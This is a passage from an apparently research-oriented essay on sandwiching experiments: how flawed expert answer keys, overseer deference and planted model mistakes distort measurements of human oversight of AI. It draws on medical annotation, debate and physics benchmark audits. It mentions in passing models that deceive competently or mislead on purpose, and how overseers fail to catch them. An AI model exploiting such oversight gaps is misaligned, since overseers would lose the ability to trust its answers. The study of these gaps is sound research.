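A medical annotation experiment shows how much these choices can matter with real people. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 Hungarian high-school students with no medical training to decide whether knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis. Each student judged the same 50 images with and without an AI assistant, in two sessions 28 days apart and in random order. In the assisted session, they recorded their own diagnosis, then saw the model's with a certainty score and a map of the areas that had influenced it, and could change their diagnosis.

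Baltay and colleagues deliberately chose the 50 images so that the assistant would match the labels in the images' public repository on 35 of them. By those labels, it missed eight diseased knees and raised seven false alarms. The assistant was also trained on other labels from the same repository.

Doctors grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 4, where grade 1 means doubtful. The study counted grade 0 as healthy and grades 2 to 4 as diseased. According to the repository, 25 of the knees were healthy, 25 were diseased, and none were doubtful. Against these labels, accuracy rose from 60.4% without the model to 65.3% with it (*p* = 0.002).

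Preliminary analysis had shown odd disagreements between the labels, the students and the model, so Baltay and colleagues recruited a radiologist and two trainee radiologists to grade the images again. The three worked separately, without seeing the old labels, the model's output or the students' answers, and then discussed their differences. They regraded all 50 images, not only those with disagreements. They judged 23 images indeterminate and reversed five labels, all from healthy to diseased. On the 27 determinate images, accuracy against the panel's labels rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, but the increase was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.178).

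The panel's standard changed both the labels and the set of images, so the corrected labels may not be why the benefit of assistance seemed to disappear. Further analyses separate the two changes. An odds ratio above 1 means that students were more likely to match the label with assistance.

| Images scored | Labels | Odds ratio | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | Repository | 1.23 | 0.002 |
| 27 determinate | Repository | 1.14 | 0.087 |
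| 27 determinate | Panel | 1.16 | 0.178 |
| 23 indeterminate | Repository | 1.37 | under 0.001 |
| All 50 | Panel, indeterminate counted as healthy | 1.02 | 0.841 |
| All 50 | Panel, indeterminate counted as diseased | 1.11 | 0.271 |

The benefit wasn't significant on the 27 determinate images even with the repository's labels, so the loss of significance came more from dropping 23 images than from correcting five labels. Comparing each student's diagnosis before and after seeing the model's output leads to the same conclusion. Under the repository's labels, seeing the output raised accuracy by 4.9 points across all the images, 7.7 points on the indeterminate ones and 2.5 on the determinate ones. Under the panel's labels, the gain on the determinate images fell to 1.5 points.

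The results don't show that assistance was useless, either. The gain of 1.5 points was barely significant (*p* = 0.046), and a separate test comparing each student's overall accuracy in the two conditions also gave a barely significant result (*p* = 0.037). The 95% confidence interval for the panel's odds ratio, 0.93 to 1.45, includes the original estimate of 1.23.

The 27 images are also unbalanced, with 21 diseased knees and six healthy ones, so a student who called every knee diseased would score 77.8%. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to healthy and diseased knees, rose by 4.9 points under the repository's labels and 4.6 under the panel's, so by that measure the benefit hardly shrank. But nearly all of the 4.6 points came from the six healthy knees, which are very little evidence for either conclusion.

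### Who relied on the model too much

Baltay and colleagues also sorted each assisted decision by whether the student accepted the model's diagnosis and whether the model was right. The reference is doubly important here because it also determines whether the model counts as right.

| Assisted decisions | Repository labels, 50 images | Panel labels, 27 images |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct diagnosis (appropriate reliance) | 50.9% | 66.4% |
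| Accepted a wrong diagnosis (over-reliance) | 15.6% | 7.8% |
| Rejected a wrong diagnosis (appropriate skepticism) | 14.4% | 14.5% |
| Rejected a correct diagnosis (unwarranted skepticism) | 19.1% | 11.4% |

Over-reliance fell by half, although the students' decisions had not changed. Dropping the indeterminate images lowered it from 15.6% to 11.4%, and relabelling five images lowered it to 7.8%. On three of those five, the model had classified the knee as diseased, as the panel did, so 101 decisions to accept its diagnosis changed from over-reliance to appropriate reliance. On the other two, the model had classified the knee as healthy, as the repository did, so 51 acceptances changed from appropriate reliance to over-reliance.

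By these counts, students made 255 assisted decisions about the five images whose labels the panel later reversed, and they rejected the label in 152 of them (60%) by calling the knee diseased. Scoring against the repository labels counted all 152 as mistakes. The students agreed with the model in 101 of these decisions and rejected both the model and the label in the other 51. If the panel was right, *r* was 0.60 and *s* was 0.40 on these images, and disagreement-only correction would have done more harm than keeping the repository labels. Five images are far too few to say whether those rates are typical.

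The rule for indeterminate images also determined what kind of over-reliance the study found. When Baltay and colleagues left those images out, every case of over-reliance was a student accepting the model's failure to spot disease. When they counted the images as healthy, 247 of 354 cases were students accepting a false alarm. When they counted them as diseased, all 533 cases were again students accepting a missed disease. Over-reliance made up 8%, 14% or 21% of the decisions scored, depending on the rule. Baltay and colleagues rightly decline to treat the direction of the errors as a finding about behaviour.

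Their personality results were even less stable. Under the repository labels, more extraverted students were less accurate, and this result remained significant after correction for testing several traits. Under the panel's labels, the association changed sign and was no longer significant. Researchers studying what kind of person makes a good overseer should expect similar instability, because these comparisons usually rest on small differences between a few dozen people.

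### How far to trust the second opinion

The panel's labels may be no better than the repository's. Before discussion, Fleiss's kappa for its members' agreement across the 50 images was only 0.381 on whether a knee was diseased and 0.181 on the full scale of grades. Kappa for whether a knee was diseased was 0.517 on the 27 determinate images, but these exclude the cases the panel found hardest. Two of the three members were still in training, and after discussion the panel sometimes gave different final grades to images that had received identical sets of grades.

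The panel also gave higher grades on average than the repository (1.43 against 1.22), so it may have had a lower threshold for calling a knee diseased. That could explain why all five reversals went the same way. Baltay and colleagues call their panel's labels a "Platinum Standard", but their other description, "a competing expert reference, not a demonstrated improvement", fits the evidence better.

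They suggest that the model seemed most helpful where it steered students towards the repository's label on images that the panel couldn't classify. That is plausible, since the model had learned from the repository. But the model agreed with the repository on only 61% of the images whose grading the panel changed, compared with 82% of the others, so it showed no sign of being particularly prone to repeat the repository's mistakes.

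The study strongly supports reporting results under both references, as Baltay and colleagues did, but it is weak evidence about which set of labels was right. It also shows why researchers should choose the scoring rule in advance. Baltay and colleagues had not registered their plan with a third party, and they built the second reference after noticing a problem in the data. Because they published the results under every rule, readers can see that the conclusion depends on which rule is used.

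### Separating certain from uncertain questions

A single corrected key doesn't show how confident the experts were in each answer. Researchers can instead have several experts answer every question independently, then report results separately for questions on which the experts agreed and questions on which they split. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) recommend this whenever even experts score poorly against the reference.

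When the reference answer is the majority vote of a group of experts and three out of five chose it, another expert with similar training will choose it about 60% of the time. On 100 such questions, that expert has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring at least 80%. If nine in ten experts agreed on each answer, the chance would be 99%. Questions with only 60% agreement do little to distinguish experts from novices, since random guessing scores 50% when there are two options.

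Elangovan and colleagues tested this by comparing language models with three radiologists on chest X-rays that five other radiologists had labelled independently. The table shows how accurately Gemini 3 Preview and the three radiologists identified medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers.

| Radiologists behind the label who agreed | X-rays | Model | Other radiologists | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
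| Three of five | 50 | 62% | 67% | 5 points |
| Four of five | 105 | 77% | 90% | 13 points |
| All five | 345 | 72% | 98% | 26 points |

The model looks almost as good as the specialists on the uncertain X-rays but is far worse on those with clear answers. A sandwiching study with many uncertain questions could likewise make unassisted overseers look nearly as good as experts, leaving little room for assistance to improve their scores.

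Grouping cases by how much the experts agree can make the groups very small. For an enlarged heart, the model and the radiologists had nearly equal F1 scores overall (0.66 and 0.68). F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On the 162 X-rays where all five radiologists agreed, the model scored 0.35 and the radiologists 0.70, but only about six of those X-rays showed an enlarged heart, and the gap in plain accuracy was 7 points. Elangovan and colleagues ask researchers to report each group's size and share of positive cases so that readers can see such weaknesses. In a sandwiching study with 100 questions, a group might contain only ten or twenty.

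When two experts disagree and a third decides, the question should stay in the uncertain group even though the key now has a single answer. Elangovan and colleagues treat the third expert's decision as one more opinion, because a different adjudicator might have decided otherwise.

Even the unanimous group can contain reference errors, since all five experts may have made the same calculation mistake. Stratifying the results therefore doesn't replace adjudication.

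Stratified results can also reveal a problem with the assistant. If an uncertain reference were merely noisy, the benefit of assistance should be smaller where experts disagree. In the knee study, it was three times as large on the images the panel couldn't classify as on the others. Those images may have been harder and left more room for real help. But overseers could also be learning the key writers' conventions from the model, so researchers who find this pattern should recheck the uncertain questions before they report a benefit.

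## Whether the overseer earned the credit or followed the model

A corrected key shows whether an overseer was right to reject the expert answer, but not why she rejected it. She may have checked a quotation or redone a calculation, or she may have accepted the model's claim without checking. Her rejection counts as accurate either way, but only the checking is evidence that the oversight method works. An overseer who accepts the model's claims without checking would also reject a correct key if the model's output wrongly contradicted it, and no one could distinguish the two rejections until the question was adjudicated.

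### The score for always agreeing

Researchers can start with the deference baseline, which is the score an overseer would get by accepting the model's answer to every question. Calculating it only requires scoring the model's answers against the same corrected key. If overseers score no higher than this baseline, their supervision has not improved on the model overall.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report two experiments in which assisted overseers failed to beat the baseline. In Study 1, 192 people from an online recruitment platform each answered four two-option questions. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Participants gave a first answer, questioned an OpenAI language model (the paper names GPT-3.5 in some places and GPT-4 in others), and then answered again. The researchers had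 tested the model on every question beforehand, and they gave each participant three questions it had answered correctly and one it had got wrong. Participants knew only that the model was usually right.

The overseers' accuracy rose from 55% to 71% (95% confidence interval 68% to 74%). They would have scored significantly higher, at 75%, by accepting all of the model's original answers (*p* = 0.007).

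Participants did much worse on the questions that the model had got wrong, which were the ones where oversight mattered. Their overall average implies that they were right on about 82% of the other questions, but they answered only 72 of these 192 correctly. That is 37.5%, which is worse than a coin flip. Still, the conversations gave them some ability to tell good answers from bad. On average, they raised their odds on the model's original answer by a factor of about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong.

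Recchia and colleagues then read the 72 conversations in which a participant ended up right although the model's original answer was wrong.

| What happened | Conversations |
|---|---|
| The participant drew out contradictions, pieced the answer together from the model's replies, or both | 40 |
| The model supported the correct answer this time | 20 |
| The participant learned nothing useful | 6 |
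| The participant apparently entered the opposite of what they meant | 4 |
| The participant already knew the answer | 1 |
| The participant broke the rules and asked an outside source | 1 |

Only the first row looks like oversight, and it covers 21% of the 192 opportunities. In the second row, participants could have reached the right answer by deferring to the model after it changed its answer, yet a simple count would include all 20 as resisting the model's mistake.

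Half the participants read the model's argument for each of the two answers before they questioned the model. They were no more accurate overall, but they did better on the questions that the model had got wrong (*p* < 0.001), a comparison the researchers had not planned. Their probabilities were less accurate than the other group's (a Brier score of 0.376 against 0.329, where lower is better). An overseer can improve her calibration score by trusting a model that is right three times out of four, even if she checks nothing.

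### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

Study 2 gave people much more opportunity to check the model's answers. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants read an answer from GPT-4, again correct 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half the participants also received the model's suggestions for what to look up.

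Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them. A separate group of ten people who did the research without any AI answer also averaged 73%. Their scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 4 to 6 in the other groups. Two of the ten beat all 106 assisted participants. This would be expected if the model's answers pulled most people towards the same choices, but ten people are too few to say much more.

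Participants stated their confidence before seeing the model's answer, after reading it, and after researching it. On average, the research made them more confident in the answer even when it was wrong, including in a second wave of participants who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people came to trust the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. An overseer who reports that she looked something up may therefore not have tested the claim on which the answer depends.

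Other studies find that assistance helps mainly where the model is right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one form of assistance that exposed people to the model's answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly. On questions it had got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), fact-checkers who saw the model's verdict with its evidence and reasoning did worse on its mistakes than people without assistance. The evidence alone did not have this effect, so researchers who want overseers to check for themselves could withhold the verdict.

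### Knowing some answers and borrowing the rest

Beating the deference baseline doesn't prove that overseers evaluated the model. Bowman and colleagues' participants did better than the model alone, but Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and suggest that part of this gain may have come from participants answering the MMLU questions they knew and accepting the model's answer on the others.

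In the original data, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on MMLU questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Participants were also less accurate when they had reset the conversation, a technique that Bowman and colleagues thought helped people cross-examine the model. On the reading questions from QuALITY, the number of messages made no difference.

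This is only weak evidence against cross-examination, because even careful overseers would presumably ask more about hard questions and get more of them wrong.

Participants could have scored about as well as they did with assistance by answering the MMLU questions they knew and accepting the model's answer on the rest. Suppose a participant is certain of some answers and guesses at random among four options on the other questions. To score 57.2% alone, as Bowman and colleagues' participants did on average, she has to know about 43% of the answers. If she gives those herself and accepts the model's answer on the remaining 57%, and the model is right on 57.2% of those too, she will score 75.6%, close to the assisted participants' average of 75.4%.

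The close match is partly luck. The model was probably weaker on the questions people didn't know, and people are sometimes certain of wrong answers, so real participants using this strategy would probably score somewhat lower. On QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72.0%, nearly 5 points below the actual score, so more of that score may have come from participants actually questioning the model.

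An overseer who works this way can reject a mistaken expert answer on her own when she knows the subject, but otherwise she rejects it only if the model does. Recchia and colleagues point out that her contribution will shrink as models' knowledge comes to include everything she knows.

### Earlier answers and planted mistakes

Researchers can narrow the doubtful cases by recording the overseer's answer before she sees the model's. If she had already rejected the key, the model did not persuade her. If she began with the keyed answer and switched to the model's, she may have checked the model's answer or deferred to it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists an independent first judgement and written reasons for both agreement and disagreement among the known safeguards against rubber-stamping.

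To find out whether the overseer switches to the model's answer selectively, researchers need questions on which the key is right and the model is wrong. A model that is right 95% of the time makes only about five mistakes in 100 questions, so researchers have to plant more.

Researchers can choose questions that the model gets wrong without being told to, as Recchia and colleagues did, or instruct it to defend a false answer. Uninstructed mistakes are closer to what an overseer would face in practice, because a model may argue differently for a claim it wouldn't otherwise make. But in 20 of the 72 successful conversations in Study 1, the model no longer made the mistake when the participant asked. A fixed written answer, like those in Study 2, avoids this problem.

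The planted questions must also have known answers. Otherwise some of the model's supposed mistakes will be errors in the answer key, and an overseer who accepts the model's correct answer will look gullible.

A useful measure is how often the overseer accepts the model's answer when it is right, minus how often she accepts it when it is wrong. Someone who always defers scores zero, and so does someone who flips a coin. In Study 1 the rates were about 82% and 62.5%, a difference of about 20 points. This measures only whether she can tell good answers from bad. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, describes earlier work that also distinguishes between following advice and being able to tell whether it is good.

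Experts need the same test. In DeepFact, a wrong AI agent talked experts out of a correct answer on 4 of 23 known-answer items.

### Whether debate corrects a false belief

Debate is another way to separate judgement from deference, because an overseer can't defer to a model that argues both sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can correct people who start out wrong. They analysed 507 human judgements from five experiments on ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and black holes.

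Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, such as that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build one. They then chose between two specific statements about the same topic. In the main debate experiment, 92 people read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the specific statements, and then chose again. In the consultancy experiment, 80 people questioned a single copy assigned to defend one of the statements, which could be the false one. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Carro and colleagues report.

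| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Accuracy after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Began wrong and switched to the true statement | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Began right and switched to the false statement | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Average confidence before and after | 58%, 68% | 57%, 73% |

People who spoke to a consultant often changed their minds, but about as often from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so their accuracy did not improve. They also became much more confident. After a debate, people who started with the wrong answer were about three times as likely to switch as people who started with the right one, and the rise in accuracy was statistically significant (*p* = 0.028).

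The evidence is weaker for the 45 people in the debate experiment who held the false general belief. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, as 13 switched to the true statement and 2 to the false one. This increase was not significant after Carro and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.163), although an exact test without that correction gives about 0.007. In the other three experiments that used debates, people with a false general belief also improved after reading one, so debate probably helps them. But in all four experiments, they were still right less than half the time.

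With only 92 judges, even the overall figure of 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Much of the improvement came from a low starting point.

Another experiment comes closer to testing understanding. After reading a debate, 89 people answered a question about a different part of the same topic. The debate would help an overseer little on this question if she had merely picked the more persuasive debater, but it should help more if she had revised her general belief. Participants were right 58.4% of the time (95% confidence interval 49% to 67%), which fits either explanation.

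Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves from sources such as NASA, and no domain experts verified them. They class as false the belief that nobody has yet made human organs by 3D printing, but someone who takes "organs" to mean whole working hearts or kidneys could defend it. A judge who kept that belief after a debate might have understood the subject well, but the researchers would count her as uncorrected.

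### Asking what is wrong with the rejected answer

Researchers can also ask the overseer what is wrong with the answer she rejected. She should first commit to her own answer, then explain why each other option is wrong without knowing which one is in the key. If the researchers tell her that an expert wrote the answer in the key, she may defer to the expert.

*FindTheFlaws* shows how to grade such explanations. It contains five datasets of long worked solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban. Experts either confirmed that a solution was correct or marked the errors in its reasoning. A reader can therefore be tested on whether she notices that a solution is flawed and on whether she finds the flaw that the experts marked. She could often pass the first test by guessing, but she could hardly ever pass the second that way.

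The researchers tested frontier models as critics and found that performance varied widely. They suggest that models that do poorly on a dataset can act as the overseer in experiments with stronger models. These results don't show how often human overseers would find the right flaw, but the expert annotations could also be used to grade their explanations.

Graders should accept an overseer's explanation for rejecting an answer only if it is true and rules out that answer. "The assistant was certain" and "it cited several studies" both fail this test. Overseers may well offer such reasons. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which users took fluent writing or the presence of citations as signs of accuracy.

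A contradiction in the model's replies is a harder case because it gives the overseer a good reason to distrust the model but usually doesn't show which answer is right. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work against a model that is consistently wrong or deceives competently.

### A score in two parts

Each answer can then receive one mark if it matches the adjudicated key and a second if the overseer also gave a correct reason. Suppose three overseers answer 40 two-option questions. On 20 of them, the expert answer is wrong and the model is right. On the other 20, the expert answer is right and the researchers have planted a mistake in the model's answer. Ana checks what the model tells her. Ben accepts it and rarely gives a reason. Cleo also accepts it, but repeats the model's explanation in her own words.

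| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key wrong, model right: correct answers | 16 | 20 | 20 |
| Key wrong, model right: correct reasons | 14 | 3 | 18 |
| Key right, model wrong: correct answers | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Key right, model wrong: correct reasons | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (answers, reasons) | (31, 26) | (20, 3) | (20, 18) |

Ben and Cleo would both score zero against the original key because they reject its answer on every question. Half of those rejections are right, but the original key can't be used to tell which. After adjudication, each gets 20 marks for the questions where the key was wrong. Both look better than Ana if only those questions are counted.

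Researchers can catch Ben from his marks for reasons, but not Cleo. When the model's answer is right, its explanation usually is too, and she can copy it. Only her responses to the questions with planted mistakes show that she was following the model, so researchers should report both marks separately for questions with and without planted mistakes.

The graders shouldn't know whether the overseer's answer was correct, or they will grade explanations more generously when the answer is right. An overseer who can't give a reason wasn't necessarily deferring to the model, since people sometimes recognise a correct answer without being able to say why. If Ben had been relying on that kind of knowledge, he should have rejected at least some of the planted mistakes.

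Recchia and colleagues also tested whether overseers' methods helped a language model. In Study 1, they showed a model a participant's conversations and told it to imitate the participant's strategy on 72 new questions. The model scored 75% unaided and 84.9% with the best strategy, though the best of 192 strategies would look good partly by luck. That strategy consisted mainly of long exchanges that prompted the model to reconsider. After Study 2, they trained GPT-4o on the research of the two best people in the unassisted group, but this did no better than asking GPT-4o directly. A method that works only for the person who invented it may depend on that person's knowledge or skill, and is of limited use for supervising models on a larger scale.

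### Whether lucky deference is good enough

One could object that if the answers are right, it doesn't matter whether the overseer understood them or followed the model. Someone who wants a correct medical or legal answer gains nothing from knowing that the overseer understood it, and a strong model may be more reliable than a careful layperson.

The invented overseers support the objection. Suppose the model answers 95 of 100 ordinary questions correctly. Ben and Cleo will also be right on 95. Ana accepts 80% of the model's right answers and rejects 75% of its wrong ones, so she will be right on only about 80. With Ana's rates, deferring gives more right answers than checking whenever the model is right more than about 79% of the time. Deferring is sensible for someone who knows the model is this reliable and for whom all mistakes are about equally bad.

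But a sandwiching study tests whether people can supervise a model whose reliability they don't know. Ben's 95% accuracy is entirely the model's, and the researchers know that figure only because they have an independent answer key. If the model's accuracy fell to 60% on harder questions, so would his, and nobody could tell from his answers. Ana's would fall only to 78% if she kept accepting and rejecting at the same rates. The model's rare mistakes can also be the most harmful, particularly if it misleads people on purpose.

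Ana's reasons are also useful in practice. Suppose her objections overturn the model's answer only when a reviewer who is never mistaken confirms her reason. Her 19 wrong objections to the model's 95 right answers would then do no harm. She gives a correct reason for rejecting 60% of the model's wrong answers, so she would correct three of the five, and the final accuracy would be 98%. Checking a reason is usually less work than answering the question, but the reviewer must still be able to recognise a good reason.

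## What to do when models match the experts who wrote the key

An answer key becomes less useful as overseers improve, even if its error rate stays the same. In the invented study of 1,000 questions, the assisted overseer is right in 48 of her 148 disagreements with the key, or 32%. Suppose a better model raises her accuracy on the correctly keyed questions from 90% to 98% but doesn't improve it on the 60 wrongly keyed ones. She would then disagree with the key about 73 times and still be right in 48 of those cases, or 66%.

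When models improve, researchers tend to write harder questions, and experts are likely to make more mistakes on those. The table shows what happens if the share of wrong keys also doubles.

| Overseer's accuracy where the key is right | Disagreements in which she is right, 6% of keys wrong | The same, 12% of keys wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48 of 148 (32%) | 96 of 196 (49%) |
| 98% | 48 of 73 (66%) | 96 of 126 (76%) |

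At some point the overseer becomes more accurate than the key. When the two agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so only their disagreements determine which is more accurate. In the original example, the key is right in 94 disagreements and the overseer in 48, so the key is 4.6 percentage points more accurate. With the better model, the overseer is still right in 48 but the key in only 19, so she leads by 2.9 points (96.9% against 94.0%). She overtakes the key once her accuracy on the correctly keyed questions passes about 95%. The study would still report her accuracy as 92.7% and treat the key as perfect.

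### An audit of physics benchmarks

Something like this has already happened in physics, at least for models working alone. A Yale-led audit by Ansari and colleagues in September 2026 covered six physics benchmarks, three of which draw on public exercises and exams. On those three, reviewers examined 152 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed. They attributed 148 of the failures to a faulty question, a wrong key or a marking error, and the other four to the model's own mistakes.

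HLE-Physics, the physics part of an expert-written set called Humanity's Last Exam, gave a similar result. Of 98 apparent failures, 86 came from a faulty question or key, 4 from marking errors and 8 from mistakes by the model. One question asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where θ₁₄ and θ₃₄ are angles between stars in the sky. The key gives −√2, but the correct answer is 2 − √2. A cosine never exceeds 1, so the ratio can't be negative, and an overseer who knows school trigonometry could reject the key without knowing any relativity.

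GPT-5.6-Sol's scores rose on all six benchmarks after correction. The table shows the five for which the scores before and after correction both come from the audit. Each score averages four attempts. The last column, calculated from the scores, gives the average number of accepted answers per attempt.

| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Score before and after | Accepted answers before and after |
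|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 26.5%, 90.2% | 26.5, 78.5 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 13.0%, 94.6% | 13.0, 70.0 |
| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 83.0%, 92.1% | 83.0, 75.5 |
| HLE-Physics | 202, 116 | 47.3%, 78.7% | 95.5, 91.3 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61.0%, 87.2% | 30.5, 42.8 |

The large rise in the HLE-Physics score came from dropping 86 of the 202 questions, all of which the model had been marked wrong on in every attempt in an earlier run. The number of accepted answers fell slightly. The model had already matched the key at least once on 104 of the 116 remaining questions. Ansari and colleagues point out that the model often solved the excluded questions correctly, so dropping them didn't just hide its failures. But 78.7% is still not an estimate of its accuracy on the original 202 questions.

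On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, most of the improvement came from correcting marking errors. Those errors also affected the ranking on PHYBench, where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-5.6-Sol by 20 points before correction and trailed it by 0.3 afterwards. A sandwiching study that chose its assistant by the original scores could have rejected a capable model because of marking errors.

CMT-Benchmark, a set of questions on condensed matter theory, provides the best evidence. Experts checked all 50 questions, whether or not the model had failed them. They found faults in 30, repaired 29 and dropped one. The same marker scored the answers before and after the corrections. But only one expert reviewed each question, and that expert could use AI tools. If those tools shared the model's misconceptions, some of its mistakes may have ended up in the new key.

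Physics PhD students reviewed the 250 apparent failures on the other benchmarks in the table. They saw the question, the key, the model's answer and a preliminary review written by an AI. Two students reviewed each of 196 questions, and one reviewed each of the other 54. The pairs disagreed on 56 of the 196 questions (28.6%), and a third review settled each disagreement.

That rate overstates how often the students disagreed about the model. They disagreed about whether it was at fault in only 22 of the 56 cases. In the other 34, one student blamed the question or key and the other blamed the marking, so neither blamed the model. Even if the model was at fault in all 22, it would account for at most 34 of the 250 failures, or 14%. The preliminary review is a bigger worry, because it could have led both students to the same wrong verdict, and their agreement would then look like confirmation.

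The audit tested no overseers, so it can't show how often people would have rejected these keys. It also put ambiguous questions and wrong keys in a single category, so the number of wrong keys is unknown. For those four benchmarks, reviewers left 252 accepted answers unchecked, which introduces the usual bias of correcting only disagreements.

A layperson may still be able to catch some of the model's remaining errors. One problem was to find the sum of three symmetry factors, quantities that physicists use when they add up diagrams. In all four attempts the model found the right factors (48, 16 and 128) but added their reciprocals. An overseer who compared the answer with the question could notice this mistake without being able to derive the factors.

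### The correction of FrontierMath

Mathematicians have had similar trouble with FrontierMath, a set of original problems that typically take a specialist several hours and sometimes days. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems for the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), an update on 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of them, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338.

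Epoch AI doesn't say how many of the errors were in the answers and how many in the wording, so the 42% can't be read as a rate of wrong keys. It is far above the 6.49% of flawed questions estimated for MMLU, as one would expect if experts err more on harder questions. Within FrontierMath, however, the hardest tier was no worse than the rest. The update changed or removed 19 of the 50 problems in that tier (38%), compared with 128 of the other 300 (43%). The hardest problems may have been vetted more carefully, or some of their errors may remain.

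On 11 May, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a full human review would follow. This is close to what an overseer does when she rejects an expert's answer with a model's help, though the reviewers set out to look for errors.

In a smaller repair in January, Epoch AI corrected a faulty problem statement and reran the problem only on the models that had scored above 10%, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The effect was surely small, but a sandwiching study that gave only its best overseers another try at a repaired question would bias its comparison in their favour.

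### Questions whose answers anyone can check

If experts can no longer supply a trustworthy key, the safest alternative is to ask questions whose answers anyone can check. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but a script can confirm them by multiplication. A program can also check a formal proof line by line. For each question, researchers write a checker that doesn't use an expert's answer, and test it on deliberately wrong answers. They then run it on both the overseer's answer and the expert's, so either can be marked wrong.

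Automatic marking does not by itself protect against mistakes in the answer key. FrontierMath required answers that a computer could score, yet two in five of its problems had errors. A script that compares an answer with the key repeats any mistake in the key. For a factoring problem, a script can avoid this by multiplying the factors back together.

Where no complete check exists, a partial one can still refute an answer. Examples include checking the sign of the star ratio, the units of a physical quantity, or whether a probability is above 1. These checks can show that a key is wrong but not that an overseer's answer is right.

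The checker can have faults, such as software tests that miss a bug, and even a perfect checker can't detect a question whose wording doesn't match what its author meant. Overseers must not have access to the checker, because they could try answers until one passes. The main drawback is that questions with such checkers come mostly from mathematics and programming, where oversight is easiest. Success there is weak evidence that people can supervise medical advice or judge a research plan.

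### Later events as a fair umpire

Medical researchers have long had to judge new tests that may be better than the reference test. Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks (2008), in *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?*, suggest looking at the cases in which the two tests disagree and using the later course of the disease, the response to treatment or a known cause as an umpire. The umpire doesn't have to be perfect, but it must distinguish the sick from the healthy and must not be biased towards either test.

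The umpire must be fair, meaning equally accurate whichever side is right. Suppose an overseer and the key disagree 100 times, and the key is right in 55 cases and the overseer in 45. A fair umpire that picks the right side 80% of the time will favour the key in 53 cases and the overseer in 47. The margin shrinks, but the key still comes out ahead. Another umpire picks the right side 90% of the time when the overseer is right and 70% when the key is. Its overall accuracy is almost the same, but it wrongly puts the overseer ahead, favouring it in 57 cases.

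This recommendation is consistent with the earlier criticism of disagreement-only correction. Disagreements alone can't show how accurate an overseer is, but they can show whether she is more accurate than the key, because shared errors lower the accuracy of both equally.

A sandwiching study could use a later outcome to settle disagreements between the overseer and the expert, such as a biopsy result, whether a repaired machine runs, or an event that both had tried to predict. Researchers would collect the answers, wait for the outcome, and have someone who doesn't know who gave each answer decide which one the outcome supports. They would have to exclude outcomes that depend on the answers. For example, if doctors treated patients according to the key's diagnosis, the medical records would tend to confirm it. Outcomes can also take years to arrive, by which time the model is obsolete.

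There is little formal guidance on when to replace a reference standard. White, Langendam and colleagues (2026), in *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests*, screened 5,396 studies and found 13 that addressed the question. Six of these established a reference for a particular disease, five of them by combining several imperfect tests. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues explain that such a composite needs a rule fixed in advance and should leave out the test under evaluation. A sandwiching study could likewise accept an answer only when two independent experts and a calculation agree, without counting the overseers or their assistant.

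### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

Researchers can also try to estimate everyone's accuracy without an answer key. A latent-class model treats the correct answers as unknown and estimates the error rates that would produce the observed pattern of agreement.

Take 1,000 questions with two options in random order, and three sources of answers: the key, an overseer and a second model that she didn't consult. Suppose each source has a fixed chance *p* of being right on any question, and that their mistakes are independent. Two sources agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

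2 × (share of questions on which they agree) − 1 = (2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1).

Suppose the key agrees with the overseer on 860 questions and with the second model on 815, while the overseer and the second model agree on 780. The left-hand side is then 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56 for the three pairs. For the key, (2*p* − 1)² is 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56, or 0.81, which makes the key 95% accurate. The same method gives 90% for the overseer and 85% for the second model. (The equations have a mirror-image solution in which all three are usually wrong, so one also has to assume that they do better than guessing.)

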